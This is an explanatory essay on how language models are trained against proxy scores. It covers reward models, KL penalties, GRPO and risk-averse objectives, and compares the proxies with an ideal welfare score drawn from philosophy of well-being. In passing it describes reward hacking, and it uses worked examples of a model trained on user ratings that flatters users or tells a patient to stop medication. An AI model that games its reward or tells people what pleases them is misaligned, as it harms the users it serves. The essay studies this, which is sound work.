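# Defining an ideal but unobservable welfare score for training language models, and replacing it with proxies

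## How a language model is trained against a score

A welfare score measures how much good a language model's response does for the people it affects. Ideally, developers would train models to give the responses with the highest scores. Nobody can observe this score, so developers use proxies, such as the opinions of paid annotators, grades from other models and user ratings.

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The text a person sends is the prompt, x, and the model's whole reply is the response, y. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A language model is therefore a rule that gives each possible response a probability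 for each prompt. Such a rule is called a policy, written π(y | x).

Suppose a person who has taken blood pressure tablets for a year feels fine and asks a model whether to stop. The model might explain that feeling fine can mean the tablets are working, warn that some medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly, and suggest what to ask the prescriber. It might instead only tell the person to see a doctor, or reply that someone who feels well can stop. The policy gives each of these replies some probability, and training changes those probabilities.

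The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model only to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2025) gave a large pretrained model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush and then continued with fragments about a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped. Some of that further training is imitation, in which developers supply questions with good answers and the model becomes more likely to write answers of that kind. Training against a score requires only a way to grade the answers the model already gives, so nobody has to supply good ones.

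### Making high-scoring responses more likely

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for training against a score. The developer has the model write several responses to a prompt, scores each one, and then adjusts the model so that the better responses become more probable and the worse ones less. In symbols, each response contributes a change of the form

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

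θ stands for the model's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers. The term with ∇ is the direction in which to move those numbers to make response y more likely. The advantage, A, is the score of y minus some baseline for the same prompt. Training makes y more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

One common choice of baseline is the average score of the other responses in the batch. Suppose the model writes four replies to the question about the tablets, and they score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. For the first reply, the other three average 0.37, so its advantage is +0.53 and training makes it more likely. The second reply's score equals the average of the other three, so its advantage is zero and training doesn't push it either way. The last has an advantage of −0.4 and becomes less likely. After many thousands of training steps on many prompts, the model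 writes high-scoring replies far more often.

The process can only reinforce what the model already produces. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified class of policies and found that how strongly training on a response changes that response's probability depends on its current probability as well as its advantage. A middling response that the model gives often can therefore gain probability at the expense of an excellent one that it gives rarely, and they proved that training can stall near the middling response for an arbitrarily long time. In the medicine case, a bare instruction to see a doctor could plausibly be such a middling response.

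### Learning the score from human comparisons

All this requires a score. When a prompt has a right answer, the score can come from checking the response against it, but many prompts have no right answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter from the same book, Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. People can say which poem they like better even though neither is correct. They also find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a score from such choices.

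**Collecting comparisons.** Annotators see a prompt with two or more responses and say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Annotators sometimes also rate how strong their preference is, but developers commonly discard that rating and keep only which response they preferred.

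**Fitting a reward model.** A reward model is a model trained on these comparisons to give any response a number, r(x, y). Developers usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs a single number in place of the next token. To connect the numbers to the annotators' choices they use the Bradley-Terry formula, under which the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

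$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives the careful reply about the tablets a reward of 2.0 and the reply that permits stopping a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that annotators would choose the careful reply with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82% of the time. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. This penalty is 0.20 if the annotator picked the careful reply and 1.70 if the annotator picked the other one, in which case fitting moves the two rewards closer together.

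The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. One could add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing any prediction. Comparisons alone therefore show which reply annotators prefer, but not whether both replies would help the person or both would do harm. The formula also gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent a group of annotators who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The same formula underlies Elo ratings in chess, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) lists several earlier papers that document its problems as a model of preferences.

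**Training the policy.** With the reward model in place, the developer no longer needs an annotator for each new response. The model writes replies to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning does the rest. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

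The symbols are as follows:

- D is the prompt distribution, meaning how often each prompt occurs, and x ∼ D is a prompt drawn from it.
- π is the policy in training, and y ∼ π(· | x) is a response that it writes to x.
- 𝔼 is an average, so the first term is the average reward over prompts and the model's responses to them.
- π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage.
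- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses the new policy writes, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when the new policy often writes things that the old one would hardly ever have written.
- β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β makes movement cheaper and lets the policy chase reward further from its starting point.

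The formula above divides the penalty by β, following *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026). Lambert's book multiplies the penalty by β instead, so a larger β there keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on responses somewhat like those the annotators compared. A policy that moves far from its starting point may find text that gets a high reward for no good reason, such as strings of rare tokens. Training then becomes reward hacking, which raises the score while lowering the value the score was meant to represent.

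The objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of β easier to see. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales so that the total is one:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Suppose only two replies about the tablets were possible, and the starting model gave the careful one (reward 2.0) 10% of the time and the permissive one (reward 0.5) 90% of the time. After training, the model would give the careful reply 33% of the time with β = 1, 69% with β = 2 and 98% with β = 4. Strong optimisation can therefore turn a moderate preference into a near-certainty. Annotators would still choose the permissive reply in 18% of comparisons, but the model trained with β = 4 would give it only about 2% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, and Dandapanthula and colleagues describe it as a simplifying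 assumption.

### Scores from other sources

The same training procedure works with any score, and developers now use several besides reward models. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade responses or to pick the better of two. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often specific to one prompt, that a judge (usually a model) uses to grade the response. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by checking the response, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing the final answer in a math solution with the known answer.

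Judges and rubrics can score open-ended replies without a human grader, but they have their own biases. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while preference data from models has little noise but a lot of bias. If that is right, adding annotators will reduce the noise in human data, but collecting more grades from the same judge will not reduce its bias.

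Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit, so many developers of reasoning models drop the KL penalty. But Shang and colleagues point out that checks on mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that no set of unit tests is complete. In the case of the person with the tablets, a program could check whether a reply mentions the prescriber, but not whether the reply was good for that person.

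### The ideal score, the costly label and the cheap score

It helps to separate three quantities that the word "score" can cover.

| | What it is | In the medicine case | Which responses have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal score, W | How good the response truly is for those it affects | How the advice truly affects that person's life | None that anyone can observe |
| Costly label, Y | The best judgement or outcome obtainable in practice | A physician's review of the reply | A few |
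| Cheap score, S | A score available for every response | An LLM judge's grade, or a thumbs-up | All |

Both Y and S are proxies, meaning observable quantities that stand in for W. They can differ from W, and from each other, in different ways. The person may well give a thumbs-up to the reply that permits stopping, because it is the answer they hoped for. A physician would probably mark that reply down, so here Y corrects S. But the physician sees only the text. Perhaps this person's tablets were causing dizzy spells, and a reply that took the wish to stop more seriously would have led to a change of prescription and prevented a fall. W depends on such facts, and on what the person actually did after reading the reply, but the physician may have had no way of knowing either.

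The letters S and Y come from Landesberg and Narayan (2025), *Causal Judge Evaluation*, where S is a judge's score on every response and Y is an expensive label on a small share of them. Other authors make a similar distinction in other notation, but they usually distinguish two levels, and they differ on what counts as the truth. Dandapanthula and colleagues give a physician's review of a drafted clinical note as an example of the "true reward", which is Y in the terms used here, and an LLM judge as the cheap substitute. In Landesberg and Narayan's main experiment, on 4,961 prompts, the expensive label also comes from a language model, GPT-5, at sixteen times the cost of the cheap judge. This is a reasonable way to test a statistical method, but the label is a much less direct measure of anyone's welfare than a physician's review would be.

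*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to W. It starts from a true objective that nobody observes and treats everything used in training as a proxy for it, but it defines that objective as what developers want. A developer might want the person with the tablets to come back tomorrow, or might want above all to avoid a lawsuit, and the reply that best serves those aims may not be the one that does the person the most good. W leaves out the developer's wishes, except to the extent that the developer is also one of the people the response affects.

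## The value of a policy as the average of an ideal score

The ideal score W(x, y) grades one response to one prompt. A developer who has to choose between models needs a grade for a whole model. The usual choice is the average of W over the prompts people send and the responses the model gives. This average is the policy value:

$$V_W(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,W(x,y)\,\big] \;=\; \sum_x D(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,W(x,y).$$

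The inner sum is the model's average score on one prompt, and the outer sum weights each prompt by how often it occurs. Suppose a model gives the careful reply about the tablets (W = 0.7) half the time and the permissive reply (W = 0.2) the other half. Its average score on that prompt is 0.45. If the prompt occurs one time in a thousand, it contributes 0.00045 to the model's value. Replacing W with Y or S gives V_Y, the average costly label, or V_S, the average cheap score.

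Several papers use the same object under other names. Shang and colleagues average a ground-truth reward, r_G, which ranges from −1 to 1 and applies only to complete responses. Their proofs concern a single prompt, so they do not have to weigh one prompt against another. Wang and colleagues write the true objective as r\*(x, y) and call its difference from the proxy on a given response the proxy gap. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, averages an intended reward in the same way, but calls true reward "an idealization" and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures. Dandapanthula and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the average and judge models by the result, so two models that help people equally can have different values because one has moved further from its starting point. V_W leaves out the penalty because, although it is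 useful in training, it has no bearing on anyone's welfare.

These papers take the average for granted. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, worked out when it is justified. They start from someone's preferences between whole models and impose four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two models.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
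- Continuity: a tiny change in a model's probabilities never reverses a strict preference.
- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is some score r(x, y) such that the person always prefers the model with the higher sum of π(y | x) r(x, y) over all prompts and responses. The proof uses ideas from the economic theory of choice under uncertainty, with prompts as states of the world and responses as outcomes. Whitfill and Slocum have the developer's preferences in mind, but the same mathematics applies to someone who cares only about welfare.

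Their sum contains no D because the score r(x, y) takes the place of the product D(x)W(x, y). We therefore cannot tell from a person's choices between models whether a prompt counts for a lot because it is common or because it is important. V_W separates the two, so we can learn how often a prompt occurs from usage records, while W has to express how much is at stake when it does.

### Which prompts count

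Suppose one model averages 0.8 on health questions and 0.3 on creative writing, while another averages 0.5 and 0.6. The first has the higher value only if more than half of the prompts are about health, so we can't say which model is better without specifying the prompt distribution D.

The ranking of real models can change with the kind of prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, used about 140,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people write a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and pick one. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which each of ten models' ratings depends on the kind of prompt. On complex coding prompts, Qwen-Max came second and Grok-4 last. On creative prompts, Grok-4 came first and Qwen-Max ninth. This reversal is well supported, since the 95% interval for Qwen-Max's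 rank was 1 to 3 on the coding prompts and 4 to 10 on the creative ones, and both of Grok-4's intervals contained a single rank. Many of the other rankings were much less certain. In a separate comparison of five older models, the votes were not enough to rank any of them above another on prompts longer than 1,127 tokens.

A modest change in the mix of prompts can also change a model's rank substantially. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. For each model, they found the language where it did best relative to the others, then added copies of existing votes in that language, up to about a tenth of the total. This raised models by as many as 15 places. Fleisig and colleagues present this as a way to cheat, but a leaderboard could shift just as much if the site became popular in a new country.

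Both studies measure votes, so they show only that V_S depends on D. V_W presumably depends on D too, because it has the same form and a model's strengths in coding or creative writing would affect how much good it does as well as how many votes it gets. Anyone claiming that one model does people more good than another therefore needs to specify what the models are used for. If a developer takes D from last year's records, the result describes the model's value for the people who used it then.

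### How much each prompt matters

If a developer could set the response to every prompt separately, the best policy would give each prompt its highest-scoring response. Finding that policy would require only the ranking of responses within each prompt, not the sizes of their scores. D would not matter either, as long as every prompt had some chance of occurring.

This is not possible with real models, because one set of parameters produces all the responses and a change that improves some can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt contain no information about which of these trade-offs between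 prompts are worth making.

The table below gives invented ideal scores for two models on three equally common prompts.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday message | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
| Suggest a soup recipe | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| Should I stop my tablets? | 0.80 | 0.10 | A |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |

Model B wins two of the three prompts, but model A has the higher value because it wins the third, about the tablets, by so much. Suppose instead that the replies about the tablets scored 0.42 for A and 0.40 for B. A would still win that prompt and lose the other two, so annotators who only picked the better reply would give the same answers. But the averages would be 0.57 for A and 0.60 for B, making B the better model. The frequency of the prompts matters too. With the original scores, B would overtake A if fewer than one prompt in fifteen were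 about the tablets.

Whitfill and Slocum formalized this observation by proving that no algorithm that uses only comparisons within prompts can always find the most preferred of the available models. Their proof uses two models, each better than the other on one prompt, and two people who agree about every pair of responses but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both people produce the same data, so the algorithm picks the same model for both, even though they prefer different models.

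The rewards that reward models assign don't reliably show how much better one reply is than another. The Bradley-Terry formula turns how often people choose a reply into a difference in reward, but that frequency reflects how easily people can tell which reply is better, and a difference can be obvious without being important. Nearly everyone would choose a reply without a spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula gives both improvements about the same size. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of replies, so the frequency can't be observed directly.

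#### Asking people for sizes

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. They collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs, with no actual payments. Giving an amount reportedly took annotators 6–10% longer per pair than just choosing the better reply. They then trained models to match these amounts and compared the results with those of ordinary DPO.

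The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred as a whole. Across 401 cases, training on payments favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the payment method was right 92% of the time and the choice method 33%. Counting wins is therefore often good enough, but the sizes of gains and losses matter when a model has one large loss and several small gains.

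The results were weaker in ordinary chatbot training. The two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When cases were weighted by the stated payment, training on payments led by 56.7% to 52.8%, but it did worse on questions of style. One would expect this pattern from a method that gives more weight to cases where annotators say the stakes are high. But annotators may misjudge the stakes. For example, someone who doesn't know that stopping a medicine suddenly can be dangerous would offer little for a warning about it.

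#### What can change without changing the ranking

Whitfill and Slocum also proved how far the score can change without changing any preference between models. We can replace r(x, y) with a·r(x, y) + b(x), where a is any positive number and b(x) is any constant for each prompt. The b(x) term adds the same amount to every model's value, so it cancels when models are compared. Rescaling the scores for only one prompt is not allowed, because that changes how much the prompt counts relative to the others.

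The constant does affect the level of the value, so a policy value of 0.7 does not indicate whether a model does good or harm until someone defines zero, for example as the result of giving no reply.

The sizes of score differences matter again when training includes a KL penalty, because the difference between two responses' scores then determines how much training changes the odds of one over the other. With β = 4, a difference of 0.05 between two birthday messages multiplies the odds by 1.2, while a difference of 0.7 between two replies about the tablets multiplies them by 16. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

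Some popular training methods discard the size of the differences between replies even when the scores contain it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), common in the training of reasoning models, subtracts the average score of a group of replies to one prompt and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one group has two birthday messages scoring 0.75 and 0.70, and another has two replies about the tablets scoring 0.80 and 0.10, both groups end up with advantages of +1 and −1, although the gap is 0.05 in the first group and 0.70 in the second.

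*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the division makes GRPO maximise the average of an increasing transformation of p, the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, rather than the average of p. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the transformation for large groups as 2 arcsin √p. Its slope is 1/√(p(1−p)), so a one-percentage-point improvement counts about 2.3 times as much near a 5% success rate as near 50%. On a set of 215,608 math problems, they calculated that the division raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, maximises the plain average of p. Extra weight on hard problems may help a model learn, but it means the training objective is no longer the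 policy value.

### Rare disasters

An average lets many small gains outweigh a rare disaster. Suppose that on some prompt one model always gives a reply worth 0.6. Another gives a reply worth 0.8 in 98% of cases and −5 in the other 2%. The second model averages 0.684, so it has the higher value.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, object to safety training that limits only average harm, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Their alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share α of outcomes. For an outcome Z,

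$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \;=\; \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The η that gives the maximum is the cutoff for the worst share. With α = 5%, the second model's worst replies are the 2% worth −5 and another 3% worth 0.8, which together average −1.52. The first model still gets 0.6, so it is now clearly better. With α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average.

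The earlier *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model for one fixed α. Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can ask for more caution with medical advice than with creative writing. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, this approach performed about as well as training a separate model for each α.

Both methods calculate CVaR within each prompt and then average over prompts. This protects people from a rare bad reply to a common question. It gives much less protection against a model that always answers one rare kind of question dangerously, because the average over prompts still dilutes that failure. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. It uses first-order stochastic dominance, under which one distribution is at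 least as safe as another only if it is no more likely to exceed any given level of cost. A weighted version of the constraint controls a broad family of risk measures that give more weight to bad outcomes.

A true welfare score weakens the case for these alternatives. If a stroke is as bad as ten thousand useful replies are good, W should already reflect that ratio, so the average will give the stroke its full weight. Rare harms are also predictable at scale. A model that gives a billion replies a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, will seriously harm about a thousand people a day. Its total effect on welfare is very nearly the number of replies times the average score.

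CVaR also breaks the independence condition. With α = 10%, a model that scores 1 in 96% of cases and 0 in the rest has a CVaR of 0.6, so it ranks above a model that always scores 0.5. If both run on a server that fails 10% of the time, and each failure scores 0, both have a CVaR of 0. The first model then no longer ranks higher, even though the failure rate is the same for both.

Risk aversion is easier to defend when the scores are proxies. A 1-to-10 grade, or a reward confined between −1 and 1, cannot rate a stroke as thousands of times worse than a clumsy sentence. An average of such scores therefore understates disasters, and giving extra weight to the worst cases partly corrects this. The right amount of extra weight depends on how much severity the proxy leaves out, so choosing α still requires judging how bad those cases are.

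### A response, a conversation or a life

The good that a reply does usually comes later. Let U be the welfare that eventually results, and define W as its expected value given the prompt and the response:

$$W(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[\,U\mid x,y\,], \qquad\text{so that}\qquad V_W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid x,y]\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[U].$$

Suppose that after the careful reply, 70% of people talk to their prescriber and end up at 0.9, 20% stop the tablets anyway and end up at 0.1, and 10% carry on as before and end up at 0.5. The reply's ideal score is then 0.63 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.70. The score for a single response can therefore include distant consequences, and the average of these scores is the average final outcome.

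This works if each person asks one question and the policy affects them only through the reply. It fails when people return, because earlier replies influence what they ask next. D then depends on the policy, and the constant b(x), which didn't affect comparisons between policies while D was fixed, can reverse them.

Suppose W measures the improvement over giving no reply. One model tells the person to see a doctor, which scores +0.2, and the person doesn't come back. Another says it is fine to stop, which scores −0.2. The person's blood pressure rises, they return with a frightening headache, and the model sends them to hospital in time, which scores +0.9. The second model averages 0.35 per response, against 0.2 for the first, because it helped cause an emergency and then handled it well.

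One solution is to score the whole conversation. The starting prompt x₁ still comes from D, and the thing being scored is the full sequence of messages, which has probability

$$D(x_1)\,\pi(y_1\mid x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1,y_1)\,\pi(y_2\mid x_1,y_1,x_2)\cdots$$

The P factors describe how the person responds. The emergency is now part of what the model led to, and the whole conversation gets a low score. Wahi allows this extension, provided the environment and the available actions stay the same for all the methods being compared. In practice, researchers often work with smaller units. For example, Avelar Menendez and colleagues split each conversation into separate comparisons.

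A developer could also keep scoring single responses and define W as the expected outcome if the same model handles the rest of the conversation. But then the score of a response depends on the policy, so training changes the score it is supposed to maximise. For example, "Write down your readings for a week and come back" is good advice only if the model can interpret the readings when the user returns.

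Some effects build up over years, such as a habit of relying on the model or a gradual loss of trust in doctors. Including them would require a unit something like a person's whole life of using the model. This unit fits the aim best but is the hardest to measure, because each person supplies only one observation, most of what happens to them has nothing to do with the model, and nobody could tell which of several thousand replies made the difference.

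Even a person's whole life can be too small a unit for scoring replies, because the effects of replies to different people can interact. Advice to keep a spare month of tablets helps one person slightly, but the same advice given to ten million people could empty the pharmacies. The value of a reply then depends on what the model tells everyone else, which no fixed W(x, y) can express. The plain average is a reasonable approximation when replies have mostly separate effects. It also requires W to have already combined the welfare of everyone a reply affects, which is a separate problem.

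### The gap between ideal and proxy value

A developer who reports V_S wants to know how far it is from V_W. For any single response, W − S = (W − Y) + (Y − S). Averaging both sides over prompts from D and responses from π gives

$$V_W(\pi) - V_S(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,W - Y\,] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,Y - S\,].$$

This is an identity, so it holds however good or bad the proxies are, but it requires all three scores to be on the same scale. As Wahi points out, such a gap changes with the proxy's units and zero point, and gaps on unrelated benchmarks are not comparable without calibration.

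The second term compares the cheap score with the costly label, both of which people can observe. A developer can have the policy write responses, obtain both measures for a random sample of them, and average the differences. Landesberg and Narayan do this after calibrating the cheap score to the label. In their benchmark, a calibration learned on one model's responses stayed accurate on average for three other models but overestimated a deliberately unhelpful model by 0.31. An average difference of zero can still hide errors that cancel, for example if the judge overrates replies to one group of people and underrates replies to another.

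The first term contains W, so we can't determine it from any sample of labels. The invented scores below show how the two terms can behave in the medicine case. In practice, nobody would know the values in the last column.

| Reply | User rating, S | Physician's review, Y | Ideal score, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful explanation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| "See a doctor" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "You can stop" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

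The careful reply does a little less good than the physician expects because some people ignore it. The permissive reply does a little less harm than expected because some people's tablets were making them dizzy. The next table applies these scores to three policies. The mix gives the percentages of careful, "see a doctor" and permissive replies, in that order.

| Policy | Mix | V_S | V_Y | V_W | E[Y − S] | E[W − Y] |
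|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30 / 50 / 20 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.45 | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| Trained on user ratings | 20 / 10 / 70 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.32 | −0.47 | +0.01 |
| Trained on physicians' reviews | 80 / 10 / 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.62 | +0.19 | −0.17 |

Training on user ratings raises the proxy score from 0.51 to 0.78, while the ideal value falls from 0.45 to 0.32. A sample of physicians' reviews would reveal the problem, because the second term drops from +0.08 to −0.47. The reviews also rank the three policies correctly, unlike the user ratings.

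But the reviews can move the estimate further from the ideal value. For the model trained on them, the average user rating (0.60) is almost equal to the ideal value (0.62) because the two errors nearly cancel. Correcting the measurable error moves the estimate to 0.79, which is much further away but would look like an improvement to anyone who saw only S and Y.

Both terms are averages under π, so a check on one policy may not hold for another. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model that rarely gives a bad output, with a judge that mistakenly rewards it. Suppose the starting model gives the bad output 1% of the time, and that this output has a true label Y of −1 and a proxy score S of 0.5, while good outputs get 0 on both. The average of Y − S is −0.015. After training on the proxy score with β = 20, the model gives the bad output more than 99% of the time, and the average is about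 −1.5.

The ideal scores in the medicine case could be different even if every rating and review stayed the same. Suppose the tablets were doing most of these people more harm than good, so that the ideal scores were 0.5 for the careful reply, 0.3 for "see a doctor" and 0.8 for permission to stop. The model trained on user ratings would then have an ideal value of 0.69, against 0.51 for the model trained on physicians' reviews, reversing their order. A million more reviews of the same kind would not reveal this reversal. A follow-up of the patients some months later might, and using it as the costly label would move part of the hidden error into the term that can be measured. Any error the follow-up missed would stay in the first term.

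## What the ideal score could measure

W stands for how much good a response does, but people disagree about what doing someone good consists in. Philosophers discuss this as the question of well-being, or welfare: what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the book *Reasons and Persons*, sorted the answers into hedonistic theories, desire-fulfilment theories and objective list theories. For scoring a model's replies, it is useful to separate five candidates:

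- Momentary satisfaction is how pleased the user is with the reply on reading it.
- Actual preference is how far the reply brings about what the person in fact wants.
- Informed preference is how far it brings about what the person would want for themselves if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes.
- Felt happiness is how much the reply improves the person's experience over their whole life, counting bad experiences as negative.
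- A list of goods covers things such as health, knowledge and friendship, which are good for people whether or not they want them.

Momentary satisfaction isn't really a theory of welfare. It is on the list because it is close to what a thumbs-up records.

### Telling the candidates apart

Felt happiness differs from momentary satisfaction mainly in its time span. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare Happiness Ethics*, describes the hedonistic theory as the view that a life goes well when the person experiences it, or its main ingredients, as agreeable or satisfying. This description doesn't specify what agreeable experiences have in common. Parfit doubted that quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy share any particular feeling. In the version of hedonism he called Preference-Hedonism, all they share is that the person wants them while having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers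 because he preferred thinking in torment to confused euphoria, so under Preference-Hedonism the torment was the better experience for him.

Desire theories also count things the person never experiences. The simplest version counts every desire, which leads to odd results. Suppose you meet a sick stranger, hope they recover, and never hear of them again. On this version, your life goes better if they recover. Parfit rejected it and considered the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. If you strongly want not to be deceived, the Success Theory counts deception as bad for you even if you never find out, while on Preference-Hedonism an undiscovered deception makes no difference.

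A desire theory also has to specify how to add desires up. In one of Parfit's cases, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which you will always have available. Neither the desire nor the dose feels pleasant or painful. Suppose the desire has a strength of 9 and your regret at being an addict has a strength of 4. A simple sum over a year gives 365 × (9 − 4) = 1,825 points of net fulfilment, so the addiction counts as a great benefit. A chatbot that gave people a craving for daily conversation and then satisfied it would also score well. Parfit preferred "global" versions, which count only preferences about a whole life or a substantial part of it. Most people would prefer not to become addicts, so a global version would not count the addiction as a benefit to them.

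Surveys often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall. A person can be satisfied with a life that contains a lot of stress and little pleasure, so a developer who uses this measure isn't measuring felt happiness. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant (2025) argues that theories based on life satisfaction are indistinguishable from the global desire theory.

On the Success Theory, which is a desire theory, deception is bad for people because they don't want it, whereas list theories treat its badness as the reason they don't want it. The two kinds of theory give different answers when someone's informed wishes are strange. Parfit borrows from John Rawls the case of a man who could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. If he knows all the facts and still prefers the grass, the Success Theory implies that counting is better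 for him. Many people find that hard to accept, but it is also hard to believe that knowledge or friendship benefits someone who neither enjoys it nor wants it. Parfit ended with a composite view on which a good life requires both valuable activities and a strong desire for them. A score based on this view would multiply the two parts rather than add them, so that either would be worth little without the other.

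### Three users

The differences matter only if they change which reply gets the higher score. Consider three users.

A woman plans to put her savings into a café whose rent would take most of its likely income. She sends her business plan to a language model, hoping to hear that it is brilliant.

A man whose wife died of a heart attack writes to a model most nights. He asks whether she would have lived if he had called the ambulance an hour earlier. She might well have, but he wants company more than the truth.

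A woman has looked after her disabled father alone for six years. She no longer wants friends, a job or a day off, and asks only how to manage on five hours' sleep.

| | Café plan | Grieving man | Carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary satisfaction | Praise | False comfort | Sleep tips only |
| Actual preference | Criticism, if she wants a working café more than praise | Depends on how much he minds deception | Sleep tips only |
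| Informed preference | Criticism | Whatever he would choose for himself, knowing the answer | Depends on whether the facts revive her wishes |
| Felt happiness | Criticism, probably | False comfort, if he never finds out | Depends on how content she is |
| List of goods | Criticism | Anything but false comfort | Sleep tips and an offer to find help |

In the café case, every theory of welfare favours criticism over praise, because the pleasure of praise lasts an evening, while losing her savings could affect her for years. The case is strong evidence against scoring replies by how pleased people are with them, but it doesn't help us choose between the theories. It also explains how *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) can argue for training models on well-being without adopting a theory of it. The paper defines well-being broadly, as the extent to which an interaction supports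 a person's functioning and life outcomes over a longer period.

Telling the grieving man "There was nothing you could have done" would probably make him feel best, and a hedonist would not object if he never learned otherwise. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, notes that most philosophers reject this conclusion because of similar examples, such as a spouse whose happiness depends on falsely believing their partner is faithful. A list that counts deception as bad rules out the false reply. The model still doesn't have to give him the medical answer tonight. It could talk with him about his wife without saying anything untrue, and that reply would do fairly well on all five candidates. Finding a better response often makes disagreements between theories less serious.

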